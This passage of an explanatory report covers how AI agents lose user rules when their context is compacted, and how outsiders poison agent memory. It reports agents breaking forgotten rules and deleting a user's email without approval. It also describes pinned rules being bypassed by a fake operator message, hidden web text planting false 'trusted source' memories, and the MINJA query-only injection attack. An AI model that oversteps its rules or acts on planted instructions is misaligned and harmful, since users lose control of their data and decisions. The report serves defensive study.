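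A rule's position also matters. The table shows how many rules gpt-oss-120b kept with OpenClaw's prompt on the tool-use histories.

| Position of the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

The researchers suspect that a rule is more likely to survive if it is close to the request for a summary, which comes directly after the history. This would explain why the length of the history makes little difference to a rule in the last message. Yue's rule was badly placed because she gave it at the start of the job, before a long series of emails.

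Emphasis helps somewhat. In the same setting, retention at 100,000 tokens rose from 24% to 38% when the rule began with "This is an important constraint", and to 36% when it began with "For the rest of this session". Using both gave 37%. In a test on chats, repeating the rule in several messages also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions. Telling the model to preserve every lasting rule from the user raised retention on chats from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 3.3% to 37.6% for a Qwen3 model.

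An agent can also neglect an old rule without any compaction. To measure compliance, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a request and two possible responses, one of which broke the rule. On the full tool-use histories, the model chose the permitted response 46% of the time without any rule and only 65% of the time with the rule in the first message. It did so about 98% of the time when the rule came directly after a summary. Keeping the entire history would therefore not have been enough to make this model reliable. The rule had to be close to the request, and restating a goal helps for the same reason.

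### A separate list of rules

Wang and colleagues suggest collecting rules in a separate list as the user states them, so that the rules don't depend on the summary. After every user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks for instructions that are meant to last. It also receives the agent's previous message, so it can interpret a request like "do that going forward", and the existing list, so it doesn't add duplicates. At each compaction, the harness puts the list after the summary.

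| History | Rules in an ordinary compaction | Rules in the separate list | Compliance without the list | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The figures for ordinary compaction are averages over six methods and exclude GPT-5.4 mini. Extraction takes at most about 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

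The list was least complete for rules about what the agent may do, which matter most for preventing accidents. It contained 88.2% of these on average, compared with 97.1% of preferences such as metric units. The scores don't measure how often the small model adds something the user never meant as a rule. The published description explains how the model adds rules, but not how it removes one that the user has withdrawn, so the list could become outdated.

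Yue's instruction might not even have made it onto the list. The small model is supposed to list only instructions that would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later, and to ignore those that concern only the current task. It could therefore leave out an order not to act on suggestions about one inbox, even though that task may last for hundreds of steps. The researchers don't report running the inbox experiment with the extractor.

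### Governance Decay: what happens when the rule is gone

A missing rule does harm only if the agent then breaks it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents do this in simulated office sessions. The agent first receives a rule, such as not to email anyone outside the company, then works through harmless tasks, and finally gets a request it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checks the agent's last action, for example by reading the recipient's address, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

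Seven models ran nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, 1,323 episodes in all. When the rule was in its original form, no model broke it. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. Without any rule, they took the prohibited action in 47%.

After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. Each figure is based on 27 episodes. In a larger run with five of the models, the rate of rule-breaking rose by an average of 37 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 43.

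The agent broke the rule only when the summary had dropped it. A language model judged 405 compacted histories from five of the models. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the rule had survived, and in 38% of the 315 where it had not. In 81 episodes that Chen had three models judge by majority vote, the rates were 0% and 40%. Outsiders can also cause such losses deliberately by planting text that leads the model to leave a rule out of its summary, and some of the 405 histories contained such text.

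Chen edited the summaries for GLM-5.1 to test whether the sessions where the rule disappeared were simply harder. The model broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it, so removing the rule is enough to cause violations. The model also broke no rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but that history is too short to exclude the effects of length that Wang and colleagues measured.

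In the coding benchmarks of the previous section, agents seldom broke the rules that summaries had dropped. Chen's results probably differ because the last request in those sessions directly calls for the prohibited action. For example, an agent that has forgotten a ban on external email does no harm until someone asks it to email an outside lawyer.

### Which rules are most at risk

| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
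|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Don't email anyone outside the company | 62 |
| Don't send status reports by email | 43 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Run database operations only in the approved region | 33 |
| Don't delete data from a live database | 14 |
| Don't read secret access keys | 10 |
| Don't reveal a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Don't switch off security logging | 0 |

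Violations rose by an average of 50 points for the first five rules, which are specific to an organisation, and by 6 points for the other four, which are general safety norms. Models have learned in training to refuse many of the actions that such norms prohibit, so they often refuse without being reminded. But they can't learn from training that a particular company sends no status reports by email.

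Yue's rule belongs in the first group. Deleting old newsletters is ordinary help with an inbox, and only her instruction made it wrong. A safety test that covers only obviously dangerous actions would miss this kind of failure.

Shorter summaries lose the rule more often. As Chen cut the permitted length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Violations also increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. A working agent's summary would normally be far longer than 15 words, so the headline figures may overstate the risk under looser limits. But violations were also common with a summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

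### Exchanging the summariser

GLM-5.1's perfect score in the main test could mean it is an especially careful agent or it writes good summaries. To separate these explanations, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it, and tested only the five organisation-specific rules. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule in 15 episodes for each combination of models.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
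|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

All three agents mostly obeyed the rule when given GLM's summaries. GLM broke it in more than half of the episodes when given DeepSeek's summaries, so its good record came mainly from its own summaries. Claude did worse with its own summaries than with DeepSeek's, though with so few episodes this may be chance.

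The table shows that the violation rate depends on both the summariser and the agent, but more on the summariser. Averaged over agents, the rate ranges from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over summaries, it ranges from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. The agent's own caution therefore matters when the rule is missing, and Chen goes too far in concluding that only the summariser causes the failure.

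A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries could therefore make an agent less safe without changing the model that acts.

### Pinning

Pinning exempts a rule from summarisation. The harness stores the rule separately, puts it back word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context contains it. This makes the rule an anchor. In Chen's main test, pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

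An agent that refused every request would also have a 0% violation rate, so Chen tested permitted requests too, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit. Three models completed 99% of these with the pinned rule, versus 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned text still caused no violations.

Pinning failed in 17% of 60 episodes when a recent message falsely claimed to come from the operator and to replace the pinned rules. Labelling the rules as impossible to override through conversation reduced the failure rate to 10%. The model can't reliably tell a false update from a real one, so Chen argues that real updates need a separate channel that text in the context can't imitate.

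The 0% in the main test also looks better than the result of the inbox experiment, where agents deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions despite a restated rule. The two experiments used different models and tasks. In Chen's test, the agent makes one decision about a fixed prohibition. The inbox agent had many chances to delete something, and its rule applied only until the user approved. Pinning the words "don't act until I tell you to" doesn't prevent an agent from wrongly believing that the user has approved.

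The harness also has to identify a rule before pinning it. Chen's method works only for rules the harness can quote, so it does not protect expectations the user never stated. The extractor from *Lost in Context Compaction* could supply the rules, but any rule it missed would still survive only if the summary included it.

### System messages and approval outside the model

The system message, or system prompt, offers similar protection if the harness doesn't compact it. Chen placed the same rules in different parts of the context and measured how much compaction increased violations.

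| Where the rule stood | Increase in violations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| System message, preserved | 0 |
| User's standing instruction | 50 |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 |
| Result of a tool call | 33 |

An operator should therefore put permanent rules in the system message. This doesn't help with a rule that a user types into a chat halfway through a job, unless the harness moves it there. It also doesn't guarantee obedience. In an earlier test, GPT-5 mini gradually stopped following a rule in its system message. The hard rule that Yue's agent wrote into its memory is weaker still, because it can help only if the harness reloads it when the agent is about to act.

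Software can enforce some rules without relying on the model. For an inbox, the harness could hold every delete command, show the user which emails it affects, and carry it out only after the user presses a button. The agent might still forget the rule, invent an approval or misread the summary, but the emails would stay where they were. The inbox experiment had no such step by design; adding one would have prevented all the unauthorised deletions.

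OpenClaw already had approval prompts for commands before the incident. An earlier February release let users receive them in Discord channels (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue's screenshots show the agent running one command after another, so evidently no prompt stopped it. It is unclear whether she had turned the feature off or had set it to allow these commands.

An approval step has to cover every way an agent can get the same result. Yue's agent managed her email by writing commands for a general command-line program, which it used both to search and to delete. A harness that blocked only a function named "delete" would have missed those deletions. Asking about every command would be safer but tedious, and people who approve dozens of harmless searches may approve a deletion without reading it. If an agent only has to make suggestions, it would be simpler to let it read the mailbox but not change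 it.

A program can easily check whether a purchase exceeds $100 or an address belongs to the company, but many rules are harder to turn into software, such as citing the best source or describing a colleague fairly. For these, the agent still needs the instruction in its context and has to follow it.

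## Memory poisoning: false memories planted by outsiders

In memory poisoning, an outsider plants false or harmful content in an agent's memory, including rules the outsider has no authority to give. Poisoned memories differ from the false notes in the Pokémon games, which the agents wrote by mistake, and from stale memories, which were once true.

Malicious text can harm even an agent without memory. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for the model to obey. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, explains that the effect typically disappears when the conversation ends. But if the agent saves the text, it may act on the instructions weeks later, in a conversation that has nothing to do with the attacker.

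TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security firm Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text invisible to human readers names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company, but the user doesn't see the page the recommendation came from.

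The attack has four stages and can fail at any of them. Someone plants the text where the agent will read it, the agent stores it, a later task leads the agent to retrieve it, and the agent then acts on it. The false booking advice has no effect if the user never travels, or if the agent checks the airline's website first. If an agent stores 98 of 100 planted statements, later retrieves half of them and acts on half of those, only about 25 have any effect. A success rate therefore means little unless we know which stage it measures.

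### Companies that ask assistants to remember them

Microsoft (2026) found companies using this technique for advertising. Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page with AI and opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law.

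All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free online tools can make such buttons, and the tools' developers promote them as a way to get more mentions from AI assistants. Microsoft compares the practice to manipulating search results.

The evidence mainly covers the first stage. After a demonstration with an invented website, the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source, so an assistant can store a planted message. But Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked on the real links, how many assistants saved the message, or whether any assistant later changed a recommendation. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of serious harm, such as an executive who signs a contract worth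 millions on a biased assistant's advice, are hypothetical.

The number of links reviewed is also missing, so the 50 prompts show that companies are trying this but not how common it is. To test influence directly, researchers could ask the same assistant for recommendations with and without the saved message and compare the answers.

Criminals seem to have been slower to adopt the technique. Kasabji told IT Pro that security researchers are still the main people demonstrating it.

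### MINJA: poisoning a memory by asking questions

Researchers can follow an attack through all four stages in controlled experiments. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack on agents that keep past questions and their own reasoning as examples in a memory shared by all users. The attacker has an ordinary account and can't edit the memory, but asks questions that lead the agent to store misleading reasoning. In a hospital, for instance, the agent might later answer a doctor's question about one patient with another patient's data.

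The researchers tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. One worked with hospital records, one shopped online and one answered exam questions. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the misleading reasoning, and the agents repeated it in 76.8% of later questions about the target. This repetition rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. On three of the four datasets, performance on unrelated questions hardly changed, so checking for a general drop in quality would not have revealed the attack.

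### Whether the rates hold in a full memory

These agents started with either an empty memory or four legitimate records, although other users' questions arrived during the attack. Dong and colleagues then varied the number of legitimate questions and kept the number of malicious ones fixed. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Task | 25 legitimate questions | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
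| Hospital records, MIMIC-III | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| Hospital records, eICU | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| Online shopping | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

Legitimate records gave substantial protection on only one of the three tasks, the one using MIMIC-III. The researchers suspect this is because MIMIC-III's questions are so short and alike that many legitimate records resemble a new question as closely as the malicious ones do.

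A later test found that legitimate memories gave much stronger protection. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a hospital agent with six legitimate entries already in its memory, two of them about the targeted patient. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to about 6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. The rates rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten entries instead of three, which must have meant loading most of its small memory.

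The experiment used only one pair of patients and a memory of six entries, which is unrealistically small. The agent also compared questions by their spelling, counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into another. Because the planted entries contained a second patient's number, legitimate entries were often the closer match.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested planted statements in a much fuller memory, using 120 questions about a user's past chats, each with its own history of roughly 250 exchanges. Karunanidhi added three short exchanges per question that stated a false answer, about 1.2% of all entries. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries made up a fifth of the retrieved text.

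The size of the memory therefore matters less than how well its legitimate entries match a later question. Karunanidhi assumed that the attacker knows what the user will ask, which is plausible for an assistant with a narrow job but less so for a general one. But he did not refine the false statements by trial and error, so a determined attacker might do better.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested office assistants that outsiders can reach only by email or calendar invitation. They filled five memory systems, such as Mem0 and Letta, with the events of a simulated work week and ran each with four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one scenario, a message falsely claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker's address. Across 16 scenarios, the agents stored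 about 98% of the planted content and acted on about 60%. ExpeL, which treats its memories as examples of past work instead of established facts, was the least vulnerable system.

*MemPoison* (2026) found that planted memories changed 55% to 67% of responses across ten agents when there was no defence. Content that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than content from users.

### Why filters miss false facts

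Many security filters look for text that gives the model orders. Karunanidhi tested one that caught 83% of hidden instructions on a standard test but none of his 360 false entries. A sentence with the wrong number of playlists looks just like one with the right number, so a filter could catch the error only if it already had the correct number. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) makes the same argument and recommends narrow rules about what an agent may store.

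A model asked to look for attacks mainly catches those that sound like attacks. In tests by Torres and colleagues, a model detected 85% of the planted messages that gave commands, but only 6% of those that politely stated false information.

A stricter filter can cause false alarms. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any question that might carry a risk. On one set of hospital records, it caught 123 of 135 malicious questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On the shopping task, it raised no false alarms but missed 82 of 135 attacks.

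Sunil and colleagues had a model give every new memory a trust score, with equally poor results. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, 54 of which were malicious.

Filters can also withhold good memories without anyone noticing. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four defences on LoCoMo conversations that contained no attack. One defence, a filter that checked each retrieved memory without access to the question or the memory's source message, withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. An audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. Accuracy didn't measurably drop, perhaps because the agent still had other memories, but the test could have missed a loss of two or three points. Together, the four defences increased the number of tokens by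 4.5%.

### Recording where a memory came from

If a false statement looks like a true one, its source may still be a clue. The system that Karunanidhi tested, his own company's product, labels each entry with the channel through which it arrived. The label adds to a retrieval score much like the one in Smallville:

score = w₁ · similarity + w₂ · trust + other terms

Trust is 0.7 for conversations with the user and 0 for web pages and tool results. The product's default weights are w₁ = 0.60 for similarity and w₂ = 0.15 for trust, so a trusted entry gains 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points. An untrusted entry offsets this gain if its similarity to the question is higher by 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. The planted entries' similarity was higher by 0.32, so the default setting had no measurable effect.

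Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.544. The table shows accuracy with and without this stronger preference for trusted sources.

| Contents of the memory | Source ignored | Trusted sources strongly preferred |
|---|---|---|
| False entries are the only untrusted ones | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False entries, plus many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
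| No false entries, but the right answers are untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% overstates how well the method works, because none of the harmless untrusted entries held an answer and removing them also removed distractions. In the last row, where the user's question depended on something the agent had read on a web page, the system never retrieved that information. The agent then usually said that it didn't know, which is safer than a false answer but makes the memory useless for research. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text from untrusted sources instead of lowering the scores of untrusted entries, but he has not tested this.

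Labels can also be wrong. If an agent summarises a web page and saves the summary as its own note, the system may label the note as trusted. The buttons that Microsoft found cause a similar problem because the request from the company behind them reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. A record of sources would attribute the request to the user unless the software also noted that the text came from a link.

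### Keeping facts apart from instructions

An agent could accept facts from strangers but no instructions. One version of the defence by Torres and colleagues calculates a risk for each candidate memory:

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction in such an email has a risk of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, which is over the limit of 0.6, so the system rejects it. But a colleague's new address has a risk of only 0.08, so a false address gets through if it seems useful. This version still let most of the planted content into memory.

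The strictest version also checks whether a statement could redirect messages, contradicts other memories or is impossible to verify, and a second model reviews the first one's verdict. It cut the share of planted content that was stored to an average of 15% with three of the four models, but Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, still stored 77%. Adding a check at retrieval lowered the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% with the three stronger models and to 20% with Llama.

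The defence reduced usefulness only slightly. With most models, A-Mem, one of the five memory systems, scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower on ordinary questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, each new memory needs up to two extra model calls, and retrieval needs more. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the defence and try to get around it. A blanket ban on stored instructions would also reduce usefulness more in an office where legitimate instructions, such as a client's new billing procedure, arrive by email.

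### Confirmation, expiry and review by the user

Forcepoint proposes that the agent ask the user before saving a doubtful memory. According to TechRadar, the system would hold back a new entry that contradicts an old one, and would be especially careful with bank details and security contacts. Forcepoint has no figures on how well this works. Users could face few questions if the system asks only about suspicious entries. In Bhowmik's tests, one detector wrongly blocked three of 750 harmless messages, so asking instead of blocking would have interrupted the user three times over those messages. The agent would still save a false address if the user approved it without checking, and the entry would then have the user's authority.

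Giving memories an expiry date limits how long a planted entry can do harm. Dong and colleagues point out that expiry doesn't stop an attacker who strikes shortly before the victim asks a question. It also deletes information that is still true, so the user has to repeat it. Separate memories for each user would block MINJA's usual route but wouldn't stop an attacker who takes over someone's account. Users would also no longer benefit from problems the agent had solved for others.

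Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. Clearing everything also removes the preferences that made the assistant useful. Reviewing entries one by one keeps the good ones, but it takes time and the user has to spot the bad ones. Bad entries would be easier to spot if the assistant showed where each entry came from. For example, a note that the user prefers a certain software supplier looks harmless until the user sees that it came from a link on the supplier's website.
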